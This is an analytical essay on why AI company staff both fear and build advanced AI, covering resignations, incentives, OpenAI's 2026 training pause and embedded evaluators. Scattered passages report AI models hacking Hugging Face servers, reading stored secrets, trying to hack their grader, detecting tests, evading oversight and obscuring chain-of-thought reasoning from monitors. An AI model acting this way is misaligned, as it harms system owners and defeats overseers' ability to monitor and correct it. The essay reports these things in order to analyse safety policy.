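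Alexander is right that companies didn't invent the danger and that regulatory capture poorly explains their lobbying record. He goes too far in calling the marketing and distraction theories clearly false, since weaker versions of both don't require a plot. He also leaves out the recruitment theory, which has the most support, and none of his arguments rebuts it.

### Why motive does not settle the truth

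Soares and Yudkowsky say they told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI was foolish, and advised Amodei against scaling AI up. They also accuse AI executives of saying different things to different audiences. But they reject the claim that the warnings are just fear-mongering, because executives' motives have no effect on how a superintelligent machine would behave. The danger may be real whether or not talking about it is profitable, so they ask people to judge the arguments about AI rather than the executives' motives.

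Suppose you put the chance of catastrophe at 5% before hearing a chief executive warn of it. If you think he had a 90% chance of giving the warning whether or not the danger was real, your estimate should stay at 5%. If you think he would have been half as likely to give it without a real danger, your estimate should rise to nearly 10% (0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.45)). A self-interested warning can therefore be worthless as evidence, but it is no reason to go below 5%, so it is a mistake to conclude that AI must be safe because its makers profit from fear.

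People who dismiss the danger deserve the same scepticism. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI start-ups could lose money from regulation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons for wanting AI unregulated have promoted the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. He grants that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI and deserve scepticism. If we ignored everyone with a financial interest, we would still have the surveys of academics and the experiments on models.

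The economist Dean Baker thinks AI executives who really believed their warnings would shut their companies down. In *The Big Whine* (Baker, 2026), he compares them to a fertiliser company that announces its product could cause millions of cancers and keeps shipping it. But a fertiliser company can't make the argument for taking part, since closing it would simply remove some poison from the world. Baker is still right to be suspicious of that argument, because a frightened executive could reach many conclusions, and this one lets them keep the company.

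Commerce can influence which warnings the public hears even when nobody is lying. Suppose a hundred researchers become equally frightened of AI. Ninety decide to write papers or campaign against it, and ten decide that careful people should build it. Investors fund the ten, and a few years later those ten run large companies and reporters ask for their views. The public then mostly hears the version of the fear that investors were willing to fund.

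People may also come to believe what they keep telling others. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball thinks that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of brilliant men making machines beyond ordinary understanding, so successfully that it now seems to believe it. He means this as a criticism, but it implies that today's warnings are sincere.

Executives' private actions are better evidence of what they believe than their public statements, since private actions can't be meant as advertising. In October 2026 Axios reported that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, probably a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. According to *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026), they were also hurrying to educate members of Congress, to shape the rules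 that politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover many scenarios and treat none of them as inevitable. Executives who thought the danger was only a sales pitch would be unlikely to plan for it, but part of the plan was to protect the companies from the political consequences.

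## Who stays at an AI company and who leaves

An employee who thinks their company is building something dangerous can leave, stay and object, or stay and keep quiet. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and objecting from within "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, his 1970 book about how people react when an organisation they depend on gets worse. His third term, loyalty, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave the organisation, but loyal members may also complain more than anyone, because they plan to stay and still hope that somebody can put things right. Umoh applied exit and voice to AI companies in September 2026, noting that staying offers access and influence, while leaving brings the freedom to speak publicly.

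Hirschman saw that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation is left with milder critics. He also saw that leaving gives little protection from a public evil, a harm that reaches people both inside and outside the organisation producing it. Someone who stops using a bad brand of toaster avoids its defects, but a researcher who quits an AI company would still die in an AI catastrophe. Hirschman warned that in such cases, as things get worse, people become more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst.

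Employees can have much more influence over a company's decisions if they threaten to leave, especially when the company would be worth little without its researchers. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff brought Sam Altman back as CEO by threatening to quit. But no group of employees has yet used such a threat to stop a company from training a model.

### Departures from 2023 to early 2026

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He told *The New York Times* that companies should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them. Hinton was 75 and famous, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have, and his departure brought his views much more attention.

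Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had at the time, but Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He asked OpenAI to put safety first. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to continue the same research. His move hurt OpenAI but did not reduce the number of companies competing to build AI.

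Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, tried to change the company before he left it. He told *The New York Times* that he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more effort guarding against AI's risks. Altman seemed to agree, he said, but little changed. Kokotajlo left in April 2024, having lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He then founded the AI Futures Project instead of joining a competitor.

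That June, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them came from things no law yet forbade. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

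1. Not to enforce agreements that stop people from criticising the company over risks, or take away money they have earned for doing so.
2. To set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. To let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

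The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Speaking out was evidently risky for them, although OpenAI had said a few weeks earlier that it would release former staff from their non-disparagement agreements.

More researchers left AI companies in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, published a resignation letter on the 9th. According to Business Today (2026), he wrote of a threshold at which human wisdom would have to grow as fast as human power, and he drew on the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford. He was leaving partly to write poetry. Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising. In a passage that BBC News quoted, she wrote that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody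 yet understands. She also feared that OpenAI might already be eroding its own principles to keep people engaged. Counting both as researchers who quit over "AI safety" would combine two very different complaints.

Hieu Pham wrote that week that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing", but he remained at OpenAI. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious damage to society.

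By July, at least one form of speaking up had become much safer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* describes *Pacing the Frontier* as a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. Amodei signed it along with his employees. The 2024 letter had asked companies to give up power over their own staff, while the 2026 petition asked a government to act on all companies at once. Employees could sign it without opposing their boss, so the larger number of signatures doesn't show that they had become bolder.

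### Coxon and Hubinger

One of the signatories was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He had spent about three years in the industry, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and said on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) pointed out that others had said much the same before.

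Coxon criticized the two companies for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. In an interview, he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and said he did not think it was cutting corners (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

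He left because he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to skip steps in overseeing its models, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said the models were already getting harder to monitor because they could detect when they were being tested. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped his colleagues justify pushing ahead. In a Wall Street Journal interview carried by To Vima, he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms humans across many tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together. He thought it "kind of insane" that this work was being done on engineers' laptops in San Francisco rather than in a desert bunker, like the Manhattan Project.

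Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, what anyone was supposed to do about the danger. That is a reasonable complaint about Coxon's posts, which mainly urged other researchers to stop putting their heads down and "call for different conditions". In interviews he was more specific, suggesting that Anthropic and OpenAI start by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement and that wider international agreements could follow. He also remained enthusiastic about AI's potential in biology and medicine. So Coxon still held much of the dual position when he quit, but he no longer thought private companies should be building such AI under the conditions of 2026.

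Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, in a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%, which is higher than the typical answer in the 2023 survey of researchers, even though his estimate covered only ten years. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed at the company.

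Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, interprets the exchange as a disagreement about one argument, that stopping leaves the frontier to whoever worries least. In her view, Coxon no longer thought this was a good enough reason to keep working, while Hubinger did. But Hubinger did not explain in his reply why he stayed. His clearest explanation dates from early 2023, when he left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for Anthropic. He expected to do better safety research close to the newest models, and he thought Anthropic was already doing some of the best such work. He conceded that its capabilities work did harm by increasing competition. As a pessimist, though, he thought risky bets could make sense, just as a football team losing in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward.

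The two men also had different jobs. The condition for joining the race is s(r − q) > a, where q is the chance of catastrophe when a careful company leads and a is the risk from a faster race. A pretraining researcher mostly adds to a by making models more capable, while an alignment researcher mostly tries to lower q. Coxon could therefore have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay, even if they agreed about everything else. The division isn't perfect, because a better-behaved model is also easier to sell, and a well-known safety researcher makes the company look more trustworthy.

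Hubinger's job also formally includes criticising Anthropic. In his posts on *evhub's Shortform*, he wrote that one of his stress-testing team's core responsibilities was to find places where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake, and he invited outsiders to suggest some. He added that they were welcome to tell him Anthropic should shut down, but that he had heard this before and didn't find it very useful. A company that pays people to criticise it will probably catch more mistakes, but it is less clear that such a team could win an argument about whether the company should exist.

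### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, has made the fullest case for working at a company one fears. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's entire future in the double digits. He thought no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thought that even the medical and economic benefits did not justify building superintelligence yet, and that the only good reason to try was that somebody else might do it anyway.

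Coxon would probably have agreed with nearly all of that. Carlsmith joined because he also thought frontier companies were better placed than outsiders to study the newest models and to support regulation. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. The industry seemed likely to be worse without Anthropic, but he noted that this comparison could mislead, because one also has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

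He did not think his decision depended on that judgement, because a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall. This is true, but many employees could tell themselves the same thing, and together they make up the organisation.

Carlsmith tried to stay free both to speak out and to leave. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he could write freely about AI in his own name and would need approval only for writing about his work there. He said that if this arrangement stopped working, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race even if no other company did, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so.

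It is hard to say in advance what should make an employee leave. In an interview that a reader quoted beneath Carlsmith's post, Karnofsky said he personally would not want to help develop an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were ambiguous, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve, which he called an "inherently difficult political judgement". That is sensible, but ambiguous signs are the most likely kind, and a worried employee who sees them could keep putting off leaving.

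### How joining and leaving select for the dual position

Even if nobody changed their mind, the dual position would be more common inside AI companies than outside because of who joins and who leaves. People who doubt AI's power seldom join, because they have little reason to devote a career to it. People who find the danger intolerable mostly stay away, and those who do join tend to leave. The table uses invented numbers to follow 1,000 imaginary researchers who all have the skills to work at a frontier developer.

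| View of AI | Researchers | Share who join | Joined | Share of these who leave | Still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not very powerful | 600 | 5% | 30 | 20% | 24 |
| Powerful, with little danger | 150 | 20% | 30 | 20% | 24 |
| Powerful and dangerous, but worth building | 150 | 20% | 30 | 20% | 24 |
| Powerful and too dangerous to build | 100 | 10% | 10 | 80% | 2 |

People who hold the dual position are 15% of the original group but 32% of the remaining staff (24 of 74). Nearly all of this change comes from hiring, since they were already 30% of those who joined. Resignations cut the share of staff who want to stop from 10% to about 3%, which removes the people who would press the company hardest, as Hirschman would have expected.

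But this process alone can't explain why so many people inside AI companies are afraid. In the table, those who see little danger increase just as much as those who see a lot. For the dual position to dominate, a company also has to attract worried people. Suppose the company is known for safety, so that 40% of the third group join and only 10% of the second. If the rates of leaving stay the same, the dual position accounts for 56% of the staff (48 of 86). That would fit Coxon's contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI, and Amodei's account of candidates who choose Anthropic for its safety practices.

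Fear also seems to drive out fewer people than the headlines suggest. To Vima described Coxon's departure as one of the first from Anthropic over AI safety, five years after the company began. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote in response to Coxon that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", though this was his impression and not a survey result. If worry regularly pushed people out, long-serving staff would probably be calmer than new ones. Senior people may be more worried because they know more, or because the earliest employees joined when few people except the worried took powerful AI seriously.

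Better data could separate these explanations. A company could ask applicants how powerful they expect AI to be, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether anyone should be building it. It could ask the same questions of people who turn down its offers, of its staff every year, and of everyone who leaves. If selection is the main cause, the mix of people would change while each person's answers stayed much the same. Answers would change after people joined if working at the company changes minds. Researchers would also need to compare worried and unworried staff with similar jobs, pay and length of service, because people leave for many reasons besides worry about AI.

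Frontier developers do not publish figures on who stays and who leaves, and the public data on turnover do not include people's motives. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm, estimated in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that Anthropic had kept about 80% of its recruits after two years and OpenAI 67%. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Worried staff may have been moving to the company they trusted more, as Leike and Coxon did, but engineers may also have been drawn by Anthropic's fast growth and the prospect of gains on its shares.

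### Salaries, shares and self-justification

A commenter under Carlsmith's post said Anthropic offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000. Such companies give much of their pay in shares, and when Coxon left, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of around $2 trillion. An employee who persuaded Anthropic to drop out of the AI race might therefore lose a lot of money. Carlsmith acknowledged this conflict of interest but decided to accept shares for the time being. He wanted money to give away, and also for security, the freedom to choose later work, and perhaps a family.

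Planning to donate shares doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Another Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that the company matches early employees' share donations three to one, on up to half their holdings. If an early employee plans to give that half away, the match quadruples the amount of charitable money that depends on the share price. A counterargument in the same discussion was that a warning may persuade colleagues more when it comes from someone who would lose money along with them.

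If shares keep worried employees in their jobs, resignations should cluster just after shares vest, when employees get to keep them. But Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. Umoh argues that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell whether their dissent is principled or an attempt to excuse their own part in it.

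One Anthropic employee told Carlsmith's readers that owning shares hardly affected their decisions, and that friends, status and the pleasure of being an insider were stronger sources of bias. A reader replied that people often don't notice what influences them, and experiments support this. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a road accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. 28% of pairs failed to agree when they learned their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. People seem to read evidence in their own favour once they know which side they are on. Carlsmith has some protection from this bias because he published his main views on AI risk before he joined a company, but a graduate who first studies the subject as an employee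 has much less.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's behaviour, and the theory predicts that people will change something to reduce it. In the classic 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks and then paid them to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20, presumably because only $20 was enough to justify the lie. By this logic, a very high salary should reduce the need to believe that one's work is good for the world, and people who took the job for the mission would feel the most pressure to believe it.

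The evidence for this effect is also weaker than its fame suggests. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated a later version of the experiment in 39 laboratories with nearly 5,000 people, who wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt free to refuse were expected to change their opinions more than those who felt obliged to write, but they did not.

In its simplest form, dissonance would also make AI staff less afraid over time, because they could remove the conflict by deciding that the product is safe. If Marks is right about senior employees, that isn't what happens. But people can also reduce dissonance by adding a belief that makes their behaviour acceptable, and "someone else will build it anyway" would work well. An employee who accepts this can keep the job and stay just as frightened, and the belief would be equally comforting whether or not it was true.

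## What companies did about their own warnings in 2026

Outsiders can compare an AI company's promises with its actions, even though they can't check what its employees privately believe. Before 2026 there was little to compare, because the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction promised nothing in it, and the few real commitments were in the companies' own safety policies. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went from describing the danger to proposing ways to slow down, though most of their proposals depended on others acting too.

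### The June paper and the July statement

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. Besides the figures on code and research, the paper reports the results of a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On average, Claude made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

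Claude did less well at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 cases in which one of its researchers had made a wrong choice, and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. People therefore still had to choose the direction, and Anthropic was unsure how long that would last.

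Scientific American quoted Anthropic's conclusion that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, went further and said Anthropic was urging a global pause. But Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and nobody can yet verify that. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, they use general-purpose equipment, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have solved such problems for nuclear missiles, but it took them decades. Anthropic acknowledged that a single company could pause immediately, but thought this would mostly change which company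 led.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of 28 July, also asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Someone who opposed slowing down now but wanted the tools ready in case they were needed later could sign it.

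A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from that day has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly half came from Anthropic, though it is far smaller than Google. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. The total passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August, including Sutskever. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

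### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pause

By then OpenAI had a more urgent reason to slow down, because two of its models had broken into Hugging Face that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

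Altman said on 28 July that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. The company gave the details three weeks later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also isolated risky work more thoroughly from the internet and put automated monitors on all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model use it covers.

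Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI's second reason for pausing was its next model, Astra, which was not involved in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge dangerous capabilities. The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards.

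Some of this was shutdown and repair work that any company would have had to do after its systems were broken into, whether or not it feared superintelligence. The hold on the largest run and the cost of the monitoring are better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI accepted them to guard against failures that had not happened yet. OpenAI may also have worried about losing staff. Several of its safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if it had not paused.

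The hold ended on 28 August, ten days after OpenAI announced it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Part of the evidence came from a test that used decoy targets to check whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. That is a big improvement, but models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in one is weaker evidence than it used to be. At Astra's launch, OpenAI admitted that the model still sometimes tries to evade human oversight, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

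Anthropic did not pause. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, it said it would not need to as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping." Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that pacing should mean taking as long as needed to meet reasonable safety standards. Only someone who could inspect the safeguards would know whether two weeks was enough by that measure.

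### Pachocki's essay

Five days after OpenAI cleared Astra for release, its chief scientist published *An Alien Mind*, an essay that is a clear example of the dual position. Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that he did not think it was right for the field as a whole to greatly speed up this research.

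Pachocki's main technical worry was about monitoring. Modern models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors can read it. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that a model has no incentive to hide a bad plan there. Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He thought these problems might be solvable. But OpenAI was deploying Astra with this kind of monitoring as a second line of defence behind the model's training, so the essay weakens the case for releasing Astra.

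Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other AI. He warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He said OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling when necessary. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He did not say what result would make OpenAI hold back again.

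### Amodei's three steps

Amodei first supported a slowdown of the whole field in September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

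The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a stronger group behaving the same way might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Although the incident involved a competitor, he also mentioned Anthropic's own, less serious incidents and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

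He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

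Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow anything down. The second and third steps limit speed, but Anthropic can't take them by itself. Amodei noted that some of the coordination they require is legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing to hold back their products, even for safety reasons.

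Amodei also made pacing sound fairly gentle, saying that it would not halt training and that progress would "still seem fast". But he hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which could require a large slowdown. If the critical level is 12 months away at the current speed, developers would have to halve their speed to gain one year and cut it to a third to gain two. If it is only 6 months away, they would have to cut their speed to a third to gain one year and to a fifth to gain two. Amodei may have a later level in mind than the botnet, in which case smaller cuts would be enough. If he means something close to it, pacing would be a drastic change for companies that compete by releasing a better model every few months.

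### Why not in 2023?

Amodei still thinks the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute called for in its 2023 letter "made little sense". He asked what developers would have done with the time, since the models of 2023 were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how building AI goes right and wrong.

This is a good argument about alignment experiments, but it leaves out the other uses of a pause. Three months earlier, Anthropic had written that verification systems take decades to build and that "we don't have that long". Governments and companies could have started building those systems in 2023 without a dangerous model to study. Amodei gives public deliberation as a reason for pacing now, and that could also have started in 2023, though six months would not have been enough to finish either job.

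His argument could also justify waiting forever to slow down, since next year's models will always teach researchers more about dangerous AI than this year's. To avoid that conclusion, it relies on the claim that today's models are already good enough to learn from and nearly dangerous enough to make studying them necessary. If that is true, developers have a fairly short period in which to slow down, and they have to recognise it while competing with one another.

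### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can do damage inside a company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model, and nobody can judge those controls by testing the model alone.

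Earlier testers also had little freedom to publish. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what it wrote, as METR (2026) disclosed. The companies gave up this control reluctantly. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of fear for their trade secrets.

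Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees got company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

METR published its first findings from this access on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A company is unlikely to volunteer that about itself, so the arrangement produced a useful finding within weeks.

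The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also shows how much Anthropic could still withhold. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That danger is real, because details of how AI accelerates research at one company could help another do the same, but a company would also want to keep those details from competitors for commercial reasons. METR was allowed to say when redactions affected its findings, so readers know that something is missing but have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence means.

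In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR from concluding that a model is unsafe to deploy. Anthropic conceded that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see.

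### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Ten days later, OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, it named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

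Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control of them or of their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week check of whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

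The assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

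These rules could easily hide the most important information. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and people often mention such signs to colleagues before anyone puts them in an official document. But the terms are better than those METR had in June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, which OpenAI had adopted voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

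### How Anthropic's scaling policy changed

Anthropic had already promised to stop even if other developers did not, but it weakened that promise a few months before it began to call for pacing. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, which Anthropic describes as the first policy of its kind. The policy set out AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. If a model reached a new level before the matching precautions were ready, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models until they were.

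Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024 to tie the precautions to particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In May 2025 it applied the third level of precautions for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give such help. The policy did place burdens on the company, though it never made Anthropic stop development.

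In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the general promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, who later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It still promised to delay development, but only if Anthropic believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also introduced regular public Risk Reports, including the one METR reviewed.

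Kaplan's reasoning applies the argument for taking part to a pause, and it is consistent with the June paper. But Anthropic gave up the version of its promise that could have hurt it the most, because it might have had to pause while its rivals carried on. From October 2024, even that version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI's framework had a similar exception, but its promise was still in force in August, and OpenAI stopped some work.

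### Promises and results

The table lists the two companies' main commitments. It leaves out *Pacing the Frontier* because employees signed it as individuals and it did not bind their employers, which included Google and Meta.

| Promise | Alone, or only if others act | Who can check | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if precautions fall behind (2023) | Alone | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic replaced it with a narrower promise in February |
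| Anthropic: slow or pause frontier work (June) | Only if others near the frontier verifiably do | Nobody yet | No pause |
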